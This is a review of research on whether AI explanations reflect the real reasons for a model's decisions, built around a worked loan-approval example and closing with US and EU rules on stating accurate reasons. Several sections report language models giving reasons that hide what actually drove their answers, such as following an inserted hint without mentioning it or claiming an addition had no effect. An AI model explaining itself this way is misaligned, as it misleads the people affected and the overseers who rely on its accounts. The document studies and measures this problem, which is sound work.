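*Show me the evidence* (2026) explains that overreliance usually means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. A plausible explanation could increase overreliance by giving people a reason to agree, or reduce it by giving them something to check. Recent experiments have found both effects.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations significantly changed participants' accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, and much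 of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further.

The researchers had not planned the analysis of wrong predictions in advance, and GPT-4o had not learned from experts' reasons for these particular decisions. Even so, its explanations were fluent and described relevant facts, so to a reader they would look like good explanations from a model taught with experts' reasons.

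*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their first answer when an AI system disagreed. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they switched about a third of the time. Written explanations seemed the most convincing kind for people with no experience of AI, whether or not the advice was correct. This helped when the advice was correct, as these people switched to it 76.7% of the time when given a written explanation, compared with 51.1% for people who had used AI before.

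The clearest evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026). In the first of its two experiments, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent. A concept bottleneck model made predictions based on six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. The difference was only just statistically significant, and each person saw just two such emails. Across all emails, showing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the prediction alone (83% versus 81%).

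An email is short, and a reader can see whether it demands an urgent reply. A wrongly detected concept is also a reason to doubt this model's prediction, because the model computes the prediction from its concepts. A mistake in the second melanoma system's feature output would be weaker evidence against its diagnosis. Across two experiments, Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks improved people's decisions only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively used the controls for changing them.

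Many people do not change a model's concepts when given the option. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) gave concept bottlenecks to 12 dermatology clinicians diagnosing skin lesions and 104 other people playing blackjack. Only seven of the clinicians and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had the option changed any concepts. Changing concepts often increased people's trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was unwarranted. People agreed with the models more, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The models also combined concepts differently from people, so recognising each concept was not enough to understand the decision.

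These mixed results are consistent with a finding described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Short reason codes have an advantage because a loan officer can look up a salary in seconds, whereas a paragraph about an applicant's prospects may contain several claims that are hard to verify. But a true reason will pass such a check even if the model did not use it to make the decision.

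## Testing whether a taught explanation is faithful

A model's explanations can match the expert's in every case and still misdescribe how the model decides. Suppose a bank has 1,000 past loan applications from two districts. Its loan officer refused every applicant with high debt and approved the rest, recording "high debt" or "acceptable debt" as the reason.

| | District A | District B | Total |
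|---|---|---|---|
| High debt, refused | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Acceptable debt, approved | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The bank trains a two-output model on these records. The label output uses only the district, so it refuses everyone in A and approves everyone in B. The explanation output uses only the debt. The labels are right for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, and the explanations are right for all of them.

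The model refuses all 475 people in district A with high debt and gives "high debt" as the reason. If software lowers the debt in their records and changes nothing else, the explanation becomes "acceptable debt", but the model still refuses all 475. If software instead changes only their district to B, the model approves all 475. Their debt had no effect on the decisions, so the explanations were not faithful.

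The bank's files contain little sign of this. The label and the explanation contradict each other in only 50 cases: 25 approvals explained by "high debt" and 25 refusals explained by "acceptable debt". Someone who reads 20 files at random has a 36% chance of seeing no contradiction.

A combined-class model can have this problem in a way that its outputs don't show. Suppose it also uses only the district, and outputs "refuse, high debt" for A and "approve, acceptable debt" for B. Its label accuracy and explanation accuracy are both 95%, and its decisions never contradict its reasons. But lowering an applicant's debt now changes neither the decision nor the reason, so the explanations are still unfaithful. They are also wrong about 50 applicants' debts.

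Researchers designed most tests of faithfulness for explanations that language models write, but several of them also work on a bank's reason codes.

### Do the label and the explanation depend on the same inputs?

Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests for models that write a label and then an explanation. In the first, robustness equivalence, Wiegreffe and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label fails at a noise level where the explanation is still sound, or the reverse, the two are probably not closely connected inside the model. The researchers scored explanations by how much they helped another model find the correct answer:

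rationale quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

On three-choice common-sense questions, label accuracy fell most steeply as the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. The model was asked what people eating hamburgers with friends are trying to do. At variances up to 15, it answered "have fun" and gave a sensible explanation, but at 20 both the answer and the explanation were garbled. Results on two other datasets were similar.

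If noise in the input disrupts both a model's decision and its explanation, that is weak evidence that the two are connected, because enough noise will disrupt any output. Noise in every field of a loan application would disrupt both outputs of the bank's two-output model, even though they use different fields. A faithful explanation might also fail the test, since noise that garbles a whole sentence can leave a one-word label unchanged.

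Feature-importance agreement is a more informative test. It measures how much a tiny change to each input word would alter the label's score, and does the same for the explanation. It then masks the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most to one output, retrains the model and checks whether the other output gets worse than it does when random words are masked. It did on all three datasets, whether the masked words were chosen for their importance to the label or to the explanation.

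Retraining can hide a mismatch, however. If the district were removed from the bank's data, the retrained label output could learn to use debt instead and become more accurate than before. Comparing the two outputs without retraining would show that the label depends on the district and the explanation on debt. But this comparison would not detect the problem in the combined-class model, because its label and explanation both depend on the district. The comparison tests whether the two outputs use the same inputs, not whether the explanation names those inputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore describe their tests as checks of necessary properties, not sufficient ones.

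### Does the explanation help an observer predict the label?

A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its outputs. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, used a second language model as the observer and measured how much the explanations helped it:

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

An explanation can produce a gain just by giving away the answer, as "the bank refused this loan" would. The researchers therefore also had the observer predict the label from the explanation alone. If it succeeded, they classed the explanation as leaking. Their score, LAS, gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

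LAS = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 900 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while the other 100 lower it by 4 points. The overall gain is 8.6 points, but LAS is only 3.

| Source of explanations | LAS, sentence pairs | LAS, common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| One model, explanation written without the label | −15.8 | −7.1 |
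| One model, explanation written from the label | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| Two models, explanation written without the label | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Two models, one explanation for each possible label | 6.7 | 10.3 |

The last arrangement writes an explanation supporting each possible answer, then picks an answer by scoring each answer and explanation together. It roughly matched people on both tasks. BLEU, which measures similarity to human wording, would not have revealed these differences. On sentence pairs, all four arrangements scored between 19 and 21.

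Three of the researchers also acted as the observer on 600 cases. Their results for individual cases correlated only moderately with the model observer's (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, which is a reason to distrust ratings as evidence of faithfulness.

LAS cannot be calculated if each reason code belongs to only one decision, because every explanation then leaks the decision and the non-leaking group is empty.

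LAS can also give high scores to empty explanations. In *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022), sentences that merely combined the question with the answer scored well on LAS, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" as the reason for answering "refrigerator". The REV score gives credit only for relevant information beyond such a restatement, but an explanation can add relevant information that the model never used.

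In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) reasoned that no explanation can be more consistent with a label than the label itself, so a measure of consistency should give the top score to a bare restatement of the label. None of the existing measures passed all three of their basic checks, partly because an observer trained on general text adds knowledge of its own. Their reasoning also shows a limit of such measures, since an explanation can be perfectly consistent with a decision without explaining it.

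### Searching for contradictions

Written explanations can contradict each other from one case to the next. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the e-SNLI pipeline, which explains how two sentences are related and then computes the label from the explanation alone. The search works backwards:

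1. Software takes one of the model's explanations and writes statements that contradict it. It might delete a "not", or turn "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "Eat implies sleep".
2. Another model, trained in reverse, receives the first sentence of the pair and a contradictory statement. It writes a new second sentence that is likely to prompt that statement.
3. The original model explains the new pair, and software checks whether the explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

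The researchers ran an automated search starting from 9,824 sentence pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 82 came from realistic sentences, which implies about 443 realistic contradictions in all, or 4.5% of the starting pairs. For example, the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" for one pair and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another. Reading through examples by hand had turned up no contradictions.

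A contradiction between explanations proves that something is wrong, but not necessarily that either explanation is unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that explains one answer by the presence of a dog in an image and another by the absence of a dog in the same image. If the model detected the dog only the first time, both explanations are faithful and one decision is based on a mistake. This could easily happen in the e-SNLI pipeline, whose labels depend on its explanations. The bank's combined-class model produces no contradictions, so a lack of them proves even less.

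### Changing the words of the input

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained an editor model to insert words that change another model's label. If that model's explanation for its new label mentions none of the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. In one case, inserting "blue" before "suit" in "A tall person in a suit" changed the label from "neutral" to "contradiction". The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue".

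The researchers tested four arrangements of label and explanation, using both the editor and randomly chosen adjectives and adverbs. The ranges below cover all four arrangements. In the third task, the model picks which of two sentences contradicts common sense.

| Task | Cases where an insertion changed the label | Of those, explanation omitted the insertion | Unfaithful, as a share of all cases |
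|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Common-sense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Sentences against common sense | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column does not estimate how often these models' ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the search tries many insertions on each case and counts the case if the explanation fails on any of them. An inserted word may also change the label indirectly, by altering how the model uses the other words. But the test is also easy to pass, because an explanation that repeated the whole input would mention every insertion.

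A related test builds a new input from the explanation. If the model explains a label by writing "X is the same as Y", X and Y become the new sentence pair, and the model should give them the same label as the original. A new pair could be built for 39% to 45% of the sentence pairs, and the test found unfaithful explanations in 8% to 10% of all cases. On the common-sense task, it found them in 23% to 40%.

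The test assumes that a faithful explanation is enough to produce the decision. As with pipelines, this assumption fails when the explanation leaves out other facts the decision depends on, such as the applicant's salary. None of the four arrangements was consistently the most faithful across both tests, so writing the explanation before the label did not reliably make it more faithful.

Another test is to mask the input words that a model names as the reasons for its label and check whether the label changes. Fayyaz and colleagues ran this test on language models and found that the words the models named were less faithful than words chosen by feature attribution. The test works badly on inaccurate models, because a model that gives nearly every case the same label will seldom change it, whichever words are masked.

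Fayyaz and colleagues then trained three of the models to classify more accurately, without teaching them to explain. For Llama 3 on sentence pairs, the overlap between the words the model named and the words people had marked fell from 43 to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap between the words found by one attribution method and the words people had marked rose from 45 to 49. The model seems to have come to rely on more sensible words while naming less sensible ones, so training a model to make better decisions does not guarantee that it will explain them better.

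### Are these tests of faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. A model that learned to imitate people's answers and explanations might produce them by separate processes, even when they agree. They consider consistency necessary for faithfulness, but think that establishing faithfulness also requires examining how the model works inside.

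They also ran the existing tests side by side on 11 models and five tasks. Several of these tests apply to reasoning that a model writes before its answer. One adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and the model fails if it follows the hint without mentioning it. Others cut the reasoning short, replace it with dots or insert a mistake, any of which should change the answer if the model relies on its reasoning. Rewording the reasoning, by contrast, should leave the answer alone. These are the shares of 100 sentence pairs that passed:

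| Test | LLaMA 2 (7B) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 65% | 58% |
| Hint | 1% | 100% |
| Reasoning cut short | 53% | 0% |
| Reasoning replaced with dots | 57% | 0% |
| Mistake added to reasoning | 58% | 0% |
| Reasoning reworded | 47% | 100% |

GPT-2, a weak early model, rarely changes its answer, however testers alter the text. It therefore gets full marks on tests where the right response is to keep the answer and none on tests where the right response is to change it. A developer who ran only one of these tests could reach very different conclusions about either model, depending on which test it was.

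Parcalabescu and Frank proposed a measure, CC-SHAP, that does not require editing the input in a special way. It estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, using Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word joins different combinations of the other words. CC-SHAP then compares the two sets of contributions:

CC-SHAP = cos(contributions to answer, contributions to explanation)

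CC-SHAP is 1 if the same words contributed to the label and the explanation in the same proportions, and 0 if no word contributed to both. For the bank's models, we can write the contributions as (debt, district). In the two-output model they are (0, 1) for the label and (1, 0) for the explanation, so CC-SHAP is 0. In the combined-class model they are (0, 1) for both, so CC-SHAP is 1, even though the explanation names the wrong cause. Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that CC-SHAP still measures consistency, though it comes closer to a model's inner workings.

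One response to their objection is to look inside the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's internal values with values from another run and measure the effect on the output. This can identify which values matter, but someone still has to work out what they represent before comparing them with a written reason.

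*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a related problem with checking written descriptions of a model's internal state. If another model can rebuild the state from the description, the description contains enough information to identify the state, but vague or hedged wording can be enough for that. To find out whether the state does what the description claims, researchers have to change the state and observe the effect on the output.

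The objection is also weaker against failed tests than against passed ones. If a bank lowers the debt listed on an application and the model still refuses the loan, the debt was not necessary for the refusal, and the claim that paying it off would have helped is wrong whatever happened inside the model.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define faithfulness by behaviour, so that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An explanation that meets this definition may not describe the model's internal process, but it should help a refused applicant predict what would happen if their circumstances changed, which is what they most need to know.

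### Testing the tests

We usually don't know a model's true reasons, so it is hard to check whether a test of faithfulness works. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, addressed this by choosing which reasons to give models. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer, usually by adding the fact to the model's instructions. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. A good test should score the "researcher" explanation above the "lawyer" one for the first copy.

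The researchers counted how often each test succeeded on two models and four tasks. Random guessing would succeed half the time. Inserting random words never succeeded, and a measure of simulatability succeeded at most 8% of the time. CC-SHAP succeeded between 35% and 90% of the time on explanations written after the answer. No test beat chance in all eight combinations of model and task. Rewording the reasoning was the most reliable test, clearly beating chance in five of them.

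A test that scores zero may be unable to tell the two explanations apart, rather than systematically preferring the wrong one. Tests that return only "faithful" or "unfaithful" often give both explanations the same verdict, and the researchers counted these ties as failures. Measuring changes in the model's probabilities breaks the ties. On simple factual questions, this raised the success rate of the test that replaces the reasoning with dots from 1% to 82%. A bank should therefore record how far the probability of refusal moves when it changes an application, as well as whether the decision changes.

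The results also depend on whether the models actually based their decisions on the false facts. On one task, a separate check favoured the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time, so the set-up may have caused some of the tests' failures there.

### Predicting newer models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related cases. Most pairs came from records on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees at risk of leaving. The models explained their own answers and had not been specially trained on experts' reasons for these tasks.

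Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second case, both with and without the explanation. In most of the datasets, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in no more than two features. The score is the share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

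If explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. The average score was highest on diabetes (43%) and lowest on moral dilemmas (6%).

Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

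Some unpredictability comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs. The researchers estimated that this randomness limited Qwen3-32B's score to at most 78%. It scored 36%, so most of its shortfall from 100% had other causes.

The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which they take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions. But the remaining gain was much larger. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Most of the predictive value therefore came from reasons that another model could supply without access to how the decision was made.

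Using real records keeps the cases realistic but preserves the correlations that can hide an unfaithful explanation. Suppose an observer learns that the bank's model refused someone for "high debt", and so predicts approval for all 500 applicants with acceptable debt. Both of the bank's faulty models approve 475 of them, so the observer is right 95% of the time. If the bank instead edits the records of the 475 refused applicants in district A to show acceptable debt, without changing their district, the observer's prediction of approval is wrong every time.

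*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests faithfulness more directly by asking a model for an edit to the input that would change its own answer. The explanation is faithful if the edit does change the answer. The study also measures the size of the edit, since a model could pass by rewriting the entire input. Edit size also matters to a rejected loan applicant, who wants to know the smallest change that would get the loan approved.

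Dhaini and colleagues had models edit their own explanations to support a different answer, then answer the question again with the edited explanation in view. If the answer changed to match, they counted the original explanation as faithful. This shows that the explanation can influence the model when it is part of the input, but not that it influenced the original answer. A model that follows any reasoning it receives would pass.

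*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that current tests do not suit the explanations language models give for their own answers. Both the answer and the explanation can vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Asking for an explanation can also affect how well the model performs the task. If a bank makes decisions without asking for explanations but asks for them when testing the model, the behaviour it tests may differ from the behaviour that affects its customers.

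### Testing reason codes

Reason codes are often easier to test than written explanations because many of them refer to a recorded fact. For everyone refused for "high debt", a bank can lower the debt to an acceptable level and rerun the model with the other facts unchanged. It should also separately change facts that the code does not mention, such as the district. Both faulty models would clearly fail, because lowering the debt would reverse none of the 475 refusals and changing the district would reverse all of them.

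A real applicant might have both high debt and a short credit history, either of which is enough for refusal. Lowering the debt alone would then not change the decision, even if the model had used it. The bank can instead correct both and then restore one at a time to see whether each leads to refusal on its own. It also has to keep related entries consistent, because an applicant whose total debt falls while their monthly repayments stay the same may not resemble anyone in the training data.

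| Test | Reason codes | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stated reason | Works if the code refers to a recorded fact | Someone must first identify the facts in the text |
| Compare the inputs behind label and explanation | Works | Works, but needs an average over many words |
| Predict the label from the explanation | Of little use if each code belongs to one decision | Works, with an adjustment for leakage |
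| Predict decisions on related cases | Works | Works |
| Search for contradictions | Count codes that do not fit the decision | Needs a way to recognise contradictory statements |
| Insert words | Change a recorded fact instead | Works |
| Rebuild the input from the explanation | Rarely possible | Possible if explanations follow templates |

Some explanations, such as an officer's judgement that an application "is not trustworthy" or a group of similar-looking skin lesions, do not correspond to any single fact that a tester can change. The tester can still compare inputs or ask observers to predict related decisions, but the evidence will be less direct.

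Passing a test supports an explanation only for the kinds of change the test made. If a bank checks 300 randomly chosen refusals and correcting the stated reason changes the decision every time, it can be 95% confident that the correction would fail to change the decision in no more than about 1% of similar refusals. The explanation could still leave out something important. Suppose a third model refuses people only if they have high debt and also live in district A. Lowering the debt would turn all 475 of its refusals into approvals, so "high debt" would pass. But all of those applicants would also have been approved with the same debt if they had lived in district B.

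## Training a model to report its own reasons

An expert's rationale is a good training target for a model that should give the reason an expert would give. But the expert writes it before the model exists, so it is a poor target for teaching the model to report why it made its own decision.

Suppose a bank trains two models on the same loan files, in which a loan officer recorded the reason for each decision. One model learns to refuse people with high debt, and the other learns to refuse people from one district, where most applicants have high debt. The officer's recorded reason, "high debt", is faithful for the first model but not for the second, and a more careful officer could not have prevented this mismatch. If the bank retrains the second model and it starts to use debt, the same recorded reason becomes faithful.

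Highlighted text has the same problem. Kamp and colleagues measured how much the words that annotators had not highlighted influenced four language models. On e-SNLI, BERT's result was very different from those of the other three, although all four had been trained on the same sentences.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a set of faithful explanations cannot be reused for other models, or even for later stages of training the same model. Training on explanations can change how a model decides, so explanations that were faithful at the start may no longer be faithful by the end.

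### Legal duties to give the actual reason

The difference between an expert's reason and the model's reason matters in law. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for the reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official commentary on the regulation.

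The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons a lender gives "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may give only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. The lender must disclose the actual reasons, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with credit.

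TED's inventors objected to explanations built from inputs that mean little to the reader, whereas Regulation B prioritizes accuracy and allows some obscurity. The regulation also requires little detail, so a notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

The commentary describes one acceptable way to choose the reasons: find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. With invented numbers, it works like this:

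| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 18 | 13 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 14 | 2 |

The main reason is length of residence, even if an officer reading the same file would have written "too much existing debt". The method takes the reason from the scoring system, so it doesn't need an expert's opinion of the case.

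Lenders can use a checklist of common reasons, much like a list of reason codes. But under the notes to Regulation B's sample forms, reproduced by the website CustomsMobile, ticking a listed reason is not enough if the lender used a different one. A TED model can easily break this rule, because it cannot give a reason such as "lives in district A" if none of its teachers wrote it.

A 2022 CFPB circular, which Chase summarised in *CFPB*, confirmed that lenders must give accurate reasons even when their models are too complex for them to fully understand. A second circular covered the sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the regulation and its commentary remain, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

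According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), Colorado will also require banks, from 1 January 2027, to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or a new account, and to let them correct mistakes. If a bank's model used an applicant's district, the bank would have to show the district, whatever reason code the model gave.

European law requires explanations of automated decisions to be both accurate and easy to understand. TED's inventors started from the law's phrase "meaningful information" about the logic of such decisions, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy, but the information she received about the assessment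 showed very good credit standing.

The court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An explanation that discloses nothing about a bank's model would not satisfy this ruling, although the ability to explain decisions this way is one advantage claimed for TED.

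The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. Someone adversely affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the final decision.

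It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the AI Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, did not change when the EU amended the Act that summer. Article 86 is outside the chapter of requirements for high-risk systems, which suggests that it follows the general date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems of this type. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) includes credit assessment among these systems. A cautious lender would assume that Article 86 already applies.

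### What a taught reason code would have to satisfy

For an automated refusal, these rules imply several conditions:

- The code names a factor that the model used for this applicant.
- The notice includes every principal reason. A model that outputs one code per case fails if two factors were decisive.
- The list covers every factor the model might rely on, so the bank has to examine the model as well as ask its officers.
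- In the EU, the applicant can understand which of their data the model used and how.

High explanation accuracy doesn't show that a model meets any of these conditions. A system that applies written rules directly can meet the first three, and so can a strict concept bottleneck if no extra information leaks through it. With other models, a bank could check each refusal before sending the notice by correcting the stated fact and rerunning the model. Meeting the conditions would not make the refusal lawful, since a bank can accurately report an illegal reason.

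The required reasons also depend on who makes the decision. If an officer decides, the CFPB's commentary requires reasons that relate to what the officer actually reviewed. If the scoring system neither clearly approves nor clearly refuses an applicant and an officer then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both the system and the officer's review. An officer who studies the file and refuses the loan because of high debt can give that reason even if the model's advice was based on the district. The officer probably can't do so if they approve every output without reading it, because the model has in effect made the decision.

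### Measuring a model's reasons and training on them

Instead of collecting reasons from experts, developers can measure what drives a model's decisions and use the results as training targets. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two versions of the language model Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, how two sentences are related, and what a news headline is about. The method has five steps:

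1. The model labels a text. For "I hate waking up early", it answers "negative".
2. Software blanks out one word at a time and records how far the probability of that label falls.
3. The word with the largest fall, such as "hate", becomes the target explanation.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on 50,000 of these targets, mixed with 10,000 examples from its original training so that it keeps its other skills.
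5. The trained model labels and explains new texts. Software blanks out the word it names, and the explanation passes if the label changes.

In step 2, the influence of word w on the model's label ŷ is

influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

If blanking out "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, the word's influence is 0.55. No person decides which word should matter, so if the model had judged the tweet by the word "early", "early" would be the target.

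The researchers also trained models to explain in two other ways: by copying the text with the important word blanked out, or by changing one word so that the label flips ("I love waking up early"). These are the shares of one-word explanations from the larger model that passed, before and after training:

| Explanation | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
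| Blank out the word | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Change the word | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Scores rose in 15 of 18 comparisons across both models. Training on correct labels without explanations gave little or no improvement in most cases, so the gains came from the explanations.

Most explanations still failed, partly because the test is strict. On a sample of tweets, even the measured targets changed the larger model's label only 30.4% of the time, probably because many tweets contain several words that support the same label. With only two labels, hardly any other single word could do better than the most influential one, so the trained model's 25.5% is fairly close to the highest possible score.

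In Doi and colleagues' experiments, the larger model's label accuracy fell from 81.5% to 59.7% on news and from 81.4% to 65.3% on sentence pairs after it learned to name words, but rose from 71.2% to 78.8% on tweets. They report no significant loss of accuracy, despite these drops. A bank would have to check for such losses, because a model that reports its reasons more faithfully may also make worse decisions.

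The researchers then tested the models on tasks they had not been trained to explain. Learning to name words in tweets raised the larger model's score by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news. The words it correctly named included "hate" and "love" in tweets and "Iraq" and "Google" in news, so it was not simply repeating words it had learned from tweets. Models trained on the other two kinds of explanation did not reliably improve on new tasks, but training on one kind often improved the others on the same task.

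### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

A model can learn to detect what influences its decisions but still not mention it in its explanations. Cheah and colleagues tested both abilities in the eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They added either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", to each question and recorded whether the addition changed the model's answer. They chose the cases so that the answer changed in about half of them.

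In the first experiment, the models learned from these records to answer yes or no when asked whether an addition had changed their answer. Performance was measured by the correlation between these yes-or-no answers and the truth, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. For hints, fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.036 to 0.664 in Llama and from 0.032 to 0.607 in Qwen. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a correlation of 0.66 means the model is right about 83% of the time.

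However, when the researchers asked these models to explain their answers, the explanations usually did not mention the influence and often stated that the added word had no effect. Learning to answer yes or no had not changed the models' explanations.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn higher rewards. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an addition that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. Always mentioning the addition would earn the reward only half the time.

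For random words, the correlation between having an influence and being mentioned reached 0.536 in Llama and 0.404 in Qwen. For hints, the paper gives 0.664 and 0.607, the same figures as in the first experiment, so one pair may be a mistake. Training on random words helped Llama slightly with hints (0.178) but did not help Qwen, and training on hints did not help either model with random words.

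Another doubt is that the records of which additions had an influence came from the models before training, and training could change the models' decisions. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from decisions drifting towards the old records, but they did not measure this drift. Doi and colleagues' targets can also go out of date, but their test reruns the trained model, so outdated targets would lower the score rather than inflate it.

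The explanations also became shorter, especially when a model classified the addition as having no effect. The shorter explanations avoid false mentions but could leave out context that a reader needs. Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the models still answered correctly or ask people to judge the explanations.

### Explaining a model that does not change

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a model to explain the original. They left the original unchanged so that the training targets would not become outdated. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: B" and recorded its answers. The copy learned to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what.

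The trained copy got both parts right in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 trained on the same records and 8.9% for an untrained copy of Qwen. Li and colleagues see the gap between the two trained models as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. In another experiment, they trained several models to describe what activates particular internal features of Llama 3.1. A copy of Llama 3.1 scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3, but the closely related Llama 3 scored 77.0. The advantage may therefore come from similar internal workings rather than from being the same model.

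The copy is a separate model that explains the original. This suits a bank that has already tested and approved its decision model, because training the explainer does not affect any decisions. But the explainer was wrong about one hint in six. Li and colleagues say that people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

For a loan application with 20 recorded facts, a bank can directly measure how each one influences the model's decision. It can change each fact in turn, rerun the model and report the change that most lowers the probability of refusal. This takes 20 extra runs and no additional training, though facts that matter only in combination would need more runs. Training an explainer is more useful for texts with thousands of words, or when someone wants the explanation in ordinary sentences.

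### Can one explanation serve both purposes?

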